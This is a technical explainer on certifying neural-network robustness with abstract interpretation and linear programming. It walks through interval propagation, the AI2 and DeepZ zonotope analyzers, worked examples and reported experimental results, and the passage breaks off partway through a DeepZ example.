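# Certifying neural network robustness with abstract interpretation and linear programming

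## What a robustness certificate proves

Robustness certification is a branch of neural network verification that aims to prove that small changes to an input leave a classifier's answer unchanged. Interest in it grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network mislabels after a slight change, often too small for a person to notice, even though it labeled the originals correctly. An attack that finds such an input proves that the network fails there. A certificate proves that no change in an exactly specified set alters the network's label for one particular input.

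Most certification methods compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of altered inputs. They can compute these bounds with abstract interpretation, a theory for reasoning about all possible runs of a program without running it, or with linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints.

### Networks and labels

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x from the previous layer and computes Wx + b, where the matrix W holds weights and the vector b holds biases, both fixed after training. An activation function is then applied to each entry z of the result. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative numbers with zero. Older networks often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and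 1, or the similar tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

For example, a layer might receive the input (2, 3, 1) and have two neurons with weights (1, 0, 2) and (1, −1, 0) and biases −1 and 0. The affine step gives 3 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, fits the same description because its matrix W repeats the filter's weights in different positions and has zeros elsewhere. Max pooling layers instead divide their input into small blocks, say of 2 × 2 values, and keep the largest value in each. The last layer outputs one score per label, and the network assigns the label with the highest score.

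The experiments repeatedly use two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane and bird.

### Local robustness and its regions

Let x be an input with label L, and let R be the perturbation region, the set of altered inputs under consideration. The network is locally robust at x if it scores L higher than every other label for every x′ in R. The margin against a rival label is the score of L minus the rival's score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, states verification as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin over R against each rival and checking that all these minima are positive. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such minima.

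The usual region is the L∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) uses this region throughout. On an MNIST image with intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε = 0.1 lets each of the 784 pixels shift independently by up to a tenth of the full scale.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) uses a brightening region instead in many of its experiments. For a parameter δ, each pixel xᵢ at or above 1 − δ may take any value from xᵢ to 1, and all other pixels keep their original values. For a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. Because the pixels brighten independently, the region includes images in which only one part has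 become lighter, as happens when a shadow covers the rest.

Both regions are boxes, products of one interval per pixel. A certificate for one of them proves nothing about inputs outside it, such as a rotation of the same image or a perturbation slightly larger than ε. It also doesn't always prove that the label is right. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines local robustness with respect to the true label, so a misclassified image can't count as robust. But Gehr and colleagues use whatever label the network assigns to x, so a network can be provably robust at x even when that label is wrong.

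### Why testing and exact search fall short

Testing cannot establish the property because there are too many points to test. Gehr and colleagues describe an image of the digit 8 in which 84 pixels lie above the threshold for δ = 0.085. With intensities stored as 64-bit numbers, the region contains more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. Even the extreme images, in which every pixel sits at one end of its interval, are too numerous to test, at 2⁸⁴. Testing them all would still not be enough, because the margin of a ReLU network can dip in the middle of a region. For example, with one input x in [0, 1], two ReLUs can compute the margin max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) − 0.1, which equals 0.4 at both ends and −0.1 at x = 0.5. An attack that follows the slope of the margin can miss such a dip, so a failed attack does not prove that the property holds.

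Exact methods rely on the fact that a ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network reduces to a single affine function on the inputs that produce those states, and a linear program can decide whether any of these inputs gives a rival the higher score. However, the number of combinations of states can reach 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended a standard linear programming algorithm to consider a ReLU's two states separately only when it has to, and they proved properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used an integer programming solver for the on/off choices. These techniques avoid many of the cases in practice, but the worst case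 remains exponential, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes for Reluplex.

There is a reason to think that no cleverer algorithm will remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. One half of the proof is easy: if someone proposes an input, a single pass through the network checks it. For the other half, they translate the 3-SAT problem into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true, and the task is to find truth values for the variables that satisfy all the clauses together. Write 1 for true and 0 for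 false. A clause with the statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network adds up the values y, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies all of them. So an algorithm that could always answer the question about networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

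The inputs of a network range over the whole interval [0, 1], so the translation has to restrict them to values at or near 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues try to do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a tiny ε. As printed, this does not work, because x = 0.5 also meets the requirement: the expression is 0 there. The conclusion still holds, because we can instead require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero, which on [0, 1] happens only at 0 and 1.

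Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists, and a certificate proves that none does. Approximation does not fully avoid this difficulty. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact verifier would certify. Fast methods can still do well on particular networks, but no one can guarantee in advance how well they will do.

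### Proof by enclosure

Finding a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output takes less computation than finding the exact set. If label L has the highest score at every point in the larger set, it has the highest score for every input in R, including untested inputs.

A verifier builds the enclosure one layer at a time, starting from a shape that contains R. For each layer, it uses a rule that turns any shape enclosing the layer's inputs into a shape enclosing all the corresponding outputs. Applying these rules in sequence gives a final shape that must contain every output the network can produce on R. Gehr and colleagues used this method to prove, with a single pass of shapes through a convolutional network, that the network labels all 10¹¹⁵⁴ of the brightened images of the digit 8 as 8.

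Although a successful proof establishes robustness, a failed proof is inconclusive. If the final shape contains a point where a rival label wins, that point may be the network's output for some input in R, in which case the network is not robust. But the approximations may instead have added the point, in which case no input in R produces it. The verifier cannot distinguish these cases from the shape alone.

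A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Reluplex is both, at least in exact arithmetic (rounding errors complicate the claim for any verifier). Verifiers that rely on enclosures alone are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to prove a property that holds. The name for this error varies in the literature. Singh and colleagues call it a false positive, while Li and colleagues call it a false negative.

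Experiments usually report verified robustness, the share of tested inputs for which the verifier finds a proof at a given ε. If the verifier is sound, this is a lower bound on the share of tested inputs that are robust, and attacks give an upper bound. For example, if a verifier proves 60 out of 100 images robust and an attack defeats 25 of the others, between 60 and 75 images are robust, and the remaining 15 are undecided. A better verifier can prove more images robust without any change to the network.

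### Interval propagation and what it forgets

The simplest enclosure records only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Verifiers can propagate these intervals through a network with a few rules. For the affine step y = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b, a verifier computes the lower bound of y by setting each xᵢ to its lower bound where its weight is positive and to its upper bound where its weight is negative. It does the opposite for the upper bound. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so the verifier only has to apply the function to the two ends of the interval. For example, ReLU maps [−1, 3] to [0, 3]. For max pooling, the new lower bound is the largest of the input lower bounds, and the new upper bound is the largest of the input upper bounds.

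Each rule gives the tightest possible interval for its own step, so the looseness comes from combining them. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1]. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂.

| Quantity | In terms of the inputs | Interval propagation | True range |
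|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y₂ | x₁ − x₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| z | 2x₁ | [−1, 3] | [0, 2] |

The bounds on y₁ and y₂ are exact, but the interval for z is twice as wide as it should be. z could reach −1 only if y₁ were 0, which requires x₂ = 0, and y₂ were −1, which requires x₂ = 1. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on x₂, so the calculation allows this impossible combination.

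The error compounds with depth. Suppose the second layer also computes w = y₁ − y₂, which equals 2x₂, and z and w pass through the same two layers again. The first output is then 4x₁, with a true range of [0, 4], but interval propagation gives [−6, 10], which is four times as wide. Each further repetition doubles this ratio. Real networks do not repeat one unfavorable pair of layers, but the error can compound in them too because they mix the same inputs repeatedly.

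If the example is changed slightly, the excess width makes the proof fail. Suppose the correct label's score is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and a rival's is x₁ − x₂. The margin is 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5 on the whole region, so the network is robust there. Interval propagation puts the first score in [0.5, 2.5] and the second in [−1, 1], so it shows only that the margin is at least −0.5, which isn't enough to prove robustness.

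Loose bounds cause further problems at the ReLUs. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's value just before the activation function. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is on throughout the region and copies its input. If u is at most 0, it is off throughout and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat the ReLU exactly, as an affine step. The neuron is unstable only when l is below 0 and u is above 0, and the verifier then has to split into cases or approximate. Suppose a ReLU follows z in the example. The true range of z is [0, 2], so the neuron is stable, but the interval [−1, 3] makes it look unstable. Losing track of dependence in one layer therefore adds approximation in the next. Small perturbations leave more room for error in the bounds, and Yang and colleagues found that a significant proportion of neurons keep the same state throughout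 a small region.

### Four ways to do better

Improvements on interval propagation differ mainly in how they track neurons' shared dependence on the inputs and how they handle unstable neurons. AI2 (Gehr and colleagues, 2018) encloses the values in zonotopes, shapes whose coordinates can share variables. At each ReLU, it splits the shape into an "on" part and an "off" part, then joins the results into one shape. DeepZ, published by Singh and colleagues later that year, keeps the zonotopes but replaces the splitting and joining with a single parallelogram around the ReLU's graph at each unstable neuron. The symbolic propagation of Yang and colleagues (2019) carries a formula for each neuron, such as z = 2x₁, through the network and replaces it with a new variable wherever an unstable neuron makes the formula invalid. *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear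 Programming* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) covers sigmoid networks, whose neurons are never simply on or off. It bounds each sigmoid with linear inequalities, combines the inequalities from all layers, and uses a solver to find the smallest margin that satisfies them.

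## AI2: splitting cases and joining shapes

Gehr and colleagues describe a ReLU network entirely with affine functions and case distinctions, such as whether a ReLU is on or off. Their analyzer, AI2, therefore needs only a few operations on shapes to carry a perturbation region from the input to the scores. They present it as the first scalable analyzer for networks with convolutional and max pooling layers.

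### Networks as conditional affine transformations

Gehr and colleagues call their building blocks conditional affine transformations, or CAT functions. A CAT function can be an affine map Wx + b, a case distinction, or a chain of CAT functions in which each takes the previous one's output. A case distinction tests linear conditions on the entries of x and applies the CAT function paired with the condition that holds.

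A ReLU layer becomes an affine map followed by one two-case function per neuron. The function ReLUᵢ looks only at entry i:

- if xᵢ ≥ 0, it returns x unchanged;
- if xᵢ < 0, it returns x with entry i replaced by 0.

Both cases are affine, since the second multiplies x by the identity matrix with its i-th row set to zero. In the earlier example, where the affine step gives (3, −1), ReLU₁ changes nothing and ReLU₂ replaces the −1 with 0.

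For max pooling, a permutation matrix first moves the values of each block next to one another. Each block then gets its own function, with one case per possible maximum. A 2 × 2 block with values a, b, c and d has four cases. The first applies when a ≥ b, a ≥ c and a ≥ d, and its matrix replaces the four entries with the single entry a. If two entries tie for the maximum, both of their conditions hold, but the two cases return the same number.

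### Shapes and the soundness condition

An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a computer can store and manipulate, such as all boxes. The abstraction function α maps a set of points X to a shape that contains it, and the concretization function γ maps a shape to the set of all points inside it. The computer stores a box as only a lower and an upper bound per coordinate, although γ of that box is usually an infinite set.

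An abstract transformer for a function f is a rule f# that takes shapes to shapes. It is sound if, for every shape a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

This is the earlier requirement on each layer's rule, written in symbols. The new shape must contain every output that f produces from points in the old one. Sound rules stay sound when applied in sequence, so AI2 only needs a sound rule for each kind of building block.

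Gehr and colleagues require a domain to supply an affine transformer, a meet, a join and an element ⊥ that represents the empty set. The meet encloses the part of a shape that satisfies given linear constraints, and the join encloses the union of two shapes. All three operations may add points but may never lose any. AI2 takes its domains from Apron, an existing library for analysing numerical programs, so it can run with boxes, zonotopes or polyhedra without changing the method.

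Gehr and colleagues compare the three domains on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, which contains nine points with integer coordinates. Computing with boxes is the interval propagation described earlier. It takes little computation, and Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, gives its complexity as linear.

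A zonotope writes every coordinate as an affine expression over shared noise symbols ε₁, …, εₘ, each of which ranges over an interval, usually [−1, 1]. (The subscripted symbols have nothing to do with the perturbation radius ε.) In matrix form, the zonotope is the set of all vectors c + Gε, where c is the centre and each column of G, called a generator, belongs to one noise symbol. Gehr and colleagues enclose the four points in

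z₀ = (1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃).

Each coordinate has the same range as in the box, but both contain 0.5ε₁, which cancels when we subtract them. The difference is x₂ − x₁ = 1 − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃, which lies between 0 and 2. This rules out the box corners (2, 1) and (0, 3) and leaves seven integer points.

Affine steps are exact on zonotopes. As *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the map Ax + b turns the centre c into Ac + b and the generators G into AG, and each coordinate ranges over its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The computation required depends on the number of noise symbols. A brightening region with 84 free pixels needs 84 symbols, so each affine step multiplies the weight matrix by 85 columns (the centre and 84 generators), whereas a box has only two numbers per neuron. According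 to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Girard introduced the zonotope domain in 2005 to analyse systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and Gehr and colleagues were the first to use it on neural networks.

A polyhedron can be any convex region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities. Around the four points, the tightest one is

x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁,

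which contains only one integer point besides the original four. Affine steps and meets are exact in this domain, and a join gives the smallest convex region around both shapes. However, Miné puts the cost of polyhedra as exponential. Better code can help a great deal: Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017), in *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, reported speedups of two to five orders of magnitude on their larger programs. But when Gehr and colleagues tried polyhedra in AI2, even their smallest networks took several days, and they left the domain out of their results.

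The choice of shape can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the next layer computes 2x₁ − x₂ and we want to prove that the result never falls below −2. This is true for the four points, where the lowest value is −1. The box gives a lower bound of only −3, so the proof fails. The zonotope gives a bound of exactly −2, which is enough, and the polyhedron gives the true minimum of −1.

### The ReLU transformer

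For the function ReLUᵢ, AI2 starts from a shape a and performs these steps:

1. It computes the meet of a with xᵢ ≥ 0 and leaves the result unchanged, because the ReLU is on there.
2. It computes the meet of a with xᵢ < 0 and sets coordinate i of the result to zero, because the ReLU is off there.
3. It joins the two results into one shape.

AI2 then repeats the procedure for the next neuron in the layer, starting from the joined shape. It handles max pooling the same way but with more cases. For a 2 × 2 block, it computes four meets and joins the results.

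This is sound because every point of a satisfies at least one of the conditions. The corresponding meet contains the point, the affine transformer keeps its image, and the join keeps everything from both parts. If the neuron is stable, one part is empty, and joining the other part with ⊥ returns it unchanged. Approximation occurs only where the range crosses zero, and this remains true of current work on zonotopes, such as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026).

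### A complete example

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the method with a layer of two neurons, which computes 2x₁ − x₂ and x₂ and applies a ReLU to each. They want to show that the second output, y₂, is at least as large as the first, y₁, for the four points above. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) uses the same layer and starting shape to explain zonotopes.

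The table lists the shapes that AI2 produces. In all of them, ε₁ and ε₃ range over [−1, 1].

| Shape | How AI2 obtains it | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Range of ε₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₀ | encloses the four inputs | 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | [−1, 1] |
| z₁ | affine step on z₀ | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | [−1, 1] |
| z₂ | meet of z₁ with x₁ ≥ 0 | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | [0, 1] |
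| z₃ | meet of z₁ with x₁ < 0 | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | [−1, 0] |
| z₄ | z₂ unchanged, ReLU on | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | [0, 1] |
| z₅ | z₃ with x₁ set to 0, ReLU off | 0 | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | not used |
| z₆ | join of z₄ and z₅ | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | [0, 1] |

The affine step gives 2(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂) − (2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃. This coordinate ranges over [−2, 2], so the first neuron is unstable and AI2 has to split.

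It does so by halving the range of ε₂ to [0, 1]. The condition x₁ ≥ 0 does not imply this restriction, because when ε₁ = 1 and ε₃ = −1, the first coordinate is 1 + ε₂, which is nonnegative even when ε₂ is negative. For example, the noise values (1, −0.5, −1) give the point (0.5, 2). z₂ no longer allows those values, but it still contains the point, because (0.5, 0, −0.5) also produces it. In fact, z₂ contains every point of z₁ with x₁ ≥ 0. When the second coordinate is fixed at 2 + b, the terms with ε₁ and ε₃ can contribute anything from −(1 − |b|) to 1 − |b| to the first coordinate. Adding a value of ε₂ from [0, 1] extends this range to 2 − |b|, so it covers all the nonnegative values that z₁ allows for that second coordinate. The meet therefore keeps every point it has to keep, although the noise symbols no longer correspond to particular inputs.

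In this example the join is easy because the line segment z₅ already lies inside z₄. The second neuron's coordinate ranges over [1, 3], so the neuron is always on and needs no approximation. The final shape z₇ therefore equals z₆.

To check the property, AI2 takes the meet of the final shape with the opposite claim, y₂ < y₁, and tests whether the result is ⊥. Here

y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ 2 − 1 − 1 = 0,

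so no point satisfies y₂ < y₁ and the proof succeeds. Interval propagation would have put y₁ in [0, 3] and y₂ in [1, 3], which shows only that the difference is at least −2.

The result is a weak inequality, and no method could prove a strict one, because the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce the outputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), which are ties. The network therefore assigns the second label to all four inputs only if it resolves ties in that label's favour. The example would fail the stricter definition of robustness, which requires a positive margin.

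The final shape also contains impossible outputs. With ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 0 and ε₃ = 1, the first output is −1, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. So AI2 cannot prove y₁ ≥ 0 here.

### Why meets and joins lose precision

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre. Cutting one along a straight line usually leaves a piece without this symmetry, so the meet has to cover that piece with a new zonotope that also includes points outside it. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010), which Gehr and colleagues cite for their meet, points out that the intersection of two zonotopes may have no smallest enclosing zonotope.

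Their own solution keeps the affine expressions and constrains the noise symbols instead. In one example, x = 5 + 5ε₁ and y = 32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5ε₂, and a program tests whether y is negative. Even when ε₂ = −1, which makes y smallest, y can be negative or zero only if ε₁ is at most −20/45, or about −0.444. Narrowing ε₁ to [−1, −0.444] shrinks the range of x from [0, 10] to about [0, 2.8]. In the other branch, where y ≥ 0, the same reasoning narrows neither symbol's interval, so the meet changes nothing.

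The same would happen in the example of Gehr and colleagues if a verifier derived the range of each symbol from the inequality x₁ ≥ 0 alone, since that inequality allows values as low as ε₂ = −1. The shape z₂ would then be as large as z₁. The proof that y₂ ≥ y₁ would still succeed, because 2 − ε₂ + ε₃ is nonnegative over the full range of the symbols, but the lower bound on y₁ would be −2 instead of −1. How much precision a split gains therefore depends a good deal on how the domain computes the meet.

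Joins can do more damage, because they can lose the dependence that zonotopes are meant to track. Ghorbal and colleagues merge the results of their program's two branches, 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and 14.93 + 13.9ε₁ + 0.97ε₃, where ε₁ is at most −0.444 in the second. Both expressions depend on ε₁, but their join, 4.86 + 4.86η₁, depends only on a new noise symbol, η₁. The join has the correct overall range, about [0, 9.7], but a later step that combined it with x would wrongly treat the two as independent, as interval propagation does.

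New symbols also slow the analysis. The general join of Ghorbal and colleagues creates one for each variable, and a network analysis performs many joins. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* recommends occasionally removing some generators to keep the analysis fast, though this loses a little more precision.

### Delaying the join

AI2 can avoid joins by storing a set of zonotopes, which represents the union of its members, and applying each later step to every member. Without a limit, each unstable neuron could double the set, and ten of them could turn one zonotope into 1,024. Gehr and colleagues therefore cap the number at N and call the result ZonotopeN. When the set exceeds N members, AI2 repeatedly picks two members whose bounding boxes have the closest centres and replaces them with their join.

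Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network for which two zonotopes succeed where one fails. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1]. The hidden neurons are

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₂ + 1),

and the scores are h₁ + 1.1h₂ − 3 for label A and −h₁ + h₂ + 1.2 for label B. The margin of B over A is 4.2 − 2h₁ − 0.1h₂. Its minimum is 0.1, at the input (1, 0), so B always wins.

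With a single zonotope, the proof fails because the join after the first ReLU produces a shape that contains an output where both scores equal 1.2. That output would require h₁ and h₂ both to be 2, but in the real network h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 0), where h₂ is 1. With two zonotopes, AI2 carries the "on" and "off" parts through the last layer separately, and neither contains a violation.

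A powerset avoids errors from joins but not those from meets. In the worked example above, the impossible output −1 comes from the meet, since z₄ already contains it before the join. Keeping z₄ and z₅ apart would not remove it.

### What AI2 proved

Gehr and colleagues trained seven fully connected networks and one convolutional network on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest fully connected network has three layers of 20 neurons, and the largest has nine layers of 200, or 1,800 neurons. Both convolutional networks have four convolutional, two max pooling and three fully connected layers. The larger one, for CIFAR-10, has about 53,000 neurons.

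The evaluation used ten images from each dataset and six brightening regions per image, with δ equal to 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085, which makes 60 properties per network. This sample is small, so a difference of ten percentage points at any one δ is a single image. The six regions for each image are also nested, so the 60 results are far from independent.

On the MNIST convolutional network, AI2 proved no properties with boxes at δ = 0.025 or above, but with zonotopes it proved eight of the ten at both 0.025 and 0.045. The gap between the domains was smaller on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, where AI2 proved the same properties with either domain at the two largest values of δ. On both networks, AI2 with zonotopes proved every property at δ = 0.001 and at least one at δ = 0.085. Each analysis finished within a minute and a half for MNIST and within an hour for CIFAR-10.

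The largest fully connected networks show a similar pattern. On MNIST, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. On CIFAR-10, it proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes.

The gain from larger powersets is less clear. Gehr and colleagues write that, on the MNIST network, Zonotope64 proved more properties than a single zonotope at each of the four largest values of δ, which implies at least 47 in total. But in their comparison with Reluplex, they report that Zonotope64 proved 45 on the same network. Both totals are higher than the single zonotope's, but 45 would be a gain of only two properties for up to 64 times as many shapes.

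Analysis with a single zonotope took less than ten seconds per property on average on the fully connected MNIST networks, and every domain in the comparison finished within a few minutes. The running time grew polynomially with N, so a user can raise N gradually to gain precision.

Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex, the exact verifier, on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per property. Up to 600 neurons, it usually finished within minutes and verified roughly the same properties as AI2, apart from some on which it crashed. This agreement suggests that AI2's approximations cost little on the smaller networks. On larger ones Reluplex often ran out of time:

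| Network | Neurons | Zonotope64, proved of 60 | Reluplex, proved of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 200 | 1,200 | 57 | 3 |
| 9 layers of 200 | 1,800 | 45 | 0 |

The table somewhat favours AI2 because it counts only proofs. Reluplex also disproved some properties of the largest network and returned inputs that violate them, which AI2 cannot do. Gehr and colleagues ran Reluplex without the time limit only on properties that AI2 had already proved. It often needed more than 24 hours, but these runs give little evidence about how the tools compare on properties AI2 could not settle.

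An independent test shows more clearly how slow large powersets can be. Anderson and colleagues had no access to the original program, so they wrote their own version of AI2 from the published transformers. They ran it on 602 brightening properties across seven networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time per property. On their convolutional network, which had the same sequence of layers as those of Gehr and colleagues, the version with 64 zonotopes timed out on every property. Gehr and colleagues had reported results only for boxes and single zonotopes on their convolutional networks, so the results do not conflict.

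Over all seven networks, the tool that Anderson and colleagues propose solved 84.7% more properties than AI2 with one zonotope and 59.7% more than AI2 with 64. AI2 therefore solved about 16% more properties with 64 zonotopes than with one, despite the timeouts. Their tool solves more properties than AI2 partly because it also searches for violations, and partly because it splits the input region and analyses the pieces separately when a proof fails.

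## DeepZ: one parallelogram for each neuron

The join that AI2 computes at each unstable neuron can rewrite the expressions of every neuron in the layer. Singh and colleagues considered this join slow and imprecise, so they built their verifier, DeepZ, without it. When a ReLU turns x into y, DeepZ writes one new affine expression for y and leaves all the other expressions in the zonotope unchanged.

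Singh and colleagues call this kind of rule pointwise. It uses only the neuron's own expression, so DeepZ can process all the neurons in a layer in parallel. The time per neuron grows linearly with the number of noise symbols. The rest of the method is the same as in AI2, except that DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval to account for rounding errors.

### The ReLU rule

Let l and u be the bounds on x. Only an unstable neuron needs a new rule. For such a neuron, the graph of y against x has a flat part from (l, 0) to the origin and a rising part from the origin to (u, u). DeepZ encloses this graph in a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two sloping sides with the same slope λ.

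The necessary height depends on the gap between the ReLU and the line y = λx, which is max(0, x) − λx. For a slope between 0 and 1, the gap is −λl at the left end, shrinks to 0 at the origin and grows to (1 − λ)u at the right end. The lower side can therefore run along y = λx, and the parallelogram has to be as tall as the larger of the two end gaps. Its width is u − l, so its area is

- (1 − λ)·u·(u − l) for λ up to u/(u − l), where the right-hand gap is the larger one;
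- λ·(−l)·(u − l) for steeper slopes, where the left-hand gap is larger.

The area shrinks as λ rises to u/(u − l) and grows again beyond it. At that slope it reaches its minimum, −u·l, and the upper side runs straight from (l, 0) to (u, u). DeepZ therefore sets

y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

Here ε_new is a new noise symbol that ranges over [−1, 1], and μ is half the parallelogram's height. y lies on the lower side when ε_new = −1 and on the upper side when ε_new = 1.

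For l = −1 and u = 1, the slope is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, which gives y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε_new. This expression ranges over [−0.5, 1], although the ReLU's output stays within [0, 1]. The lower bound is u·l/(u − l), which is negative for every unstable neuron, so it is always too low.

Interval propagation gives y the correct range, [0, 1], but loses how y depends on x. Suppose another neuron in the same layer computes x + 1, which is never negative here, and the next layer subtracts y from it. The true range of the difference is [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives [−1, 2], while DeepZ gives [0, 1.5]. Neither enclosure contains the other, so the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls them incomparable, even though the parallelogram has the smaller area (1 instead of 2).

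Minimising the area also minimises the largest possible error. The width is fixed, so the area is proportional to the height, and y can lie at most half the height from the parallelogram's centre line. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule by minimising this error. Its printed formula omits the shift of the centre by μ, without which the zonotope would miss the point (u, u). It traces the rule to *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018), a paper on training by three of DeepZ's five authors. The rule is still used in 2026, for example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

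In the published reviews of the DeepZ paper, one anonymous reviewer asked why the enclosure has to be a parallelogram, when the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) fits the ReLU graph better. The triangle has half the area and excludes negative outputs, but a zonotope cannot be a triangle because it is symmetric about its centre. With the parallelogram, every neuron keeps a single affine expression, and the next affine step is still a matrix multiplication. The triangle needs two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Singh, Gehr and colleagues later ruled out using two lower bounds in a different domain (*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, 2019), because the number of constraints could explode as the analysis proceeds.

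### Two small networks

Minimising the parallelogram's area at each neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound on the margin. A rule could instead minimise the volume of the whole zonotope, but Singh and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation. Such a rule would also not be pointwise. The two small networks from the discussion of AI2 show the advantages and disadvantages of the area rule.

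AI2 fails with a single zonotope on the network of Anderson and colleagues, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [0, 1]. The first hidden neuron applies a ReLU to x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, which ranges over [−2, 2]. So λ and μ are both 0.5, and DeepZ obtains

h₁ = 0.5(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) + 0.5 + 0.5ε_new.

The second hidden neuron is always on, so h₂ = 3x₂ + 1. Substituting both into the margin, 4.2 − 2h₁ − 0.1h₂, gives

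2.1 − x₁ + 2.7x₂ − ε_new.

The smallest value is 0.1, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and ε_new = 1, so DeepZ proves robustness with one zonotope. The bound is also exact, because at the worst input, (1, 0), the first neuron's input equals its upper bound of 2, where the top of the parallelogram touches the ReLU's graph.

In the worked example of Gehr and colleagues, AI2 does better. The first neuron's input is 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which again ranges over [−2, 2], and the second output is y₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃. The DeepZ rule gives

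y₁ = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ − 0.25ε₃ + 0.5ε_new,

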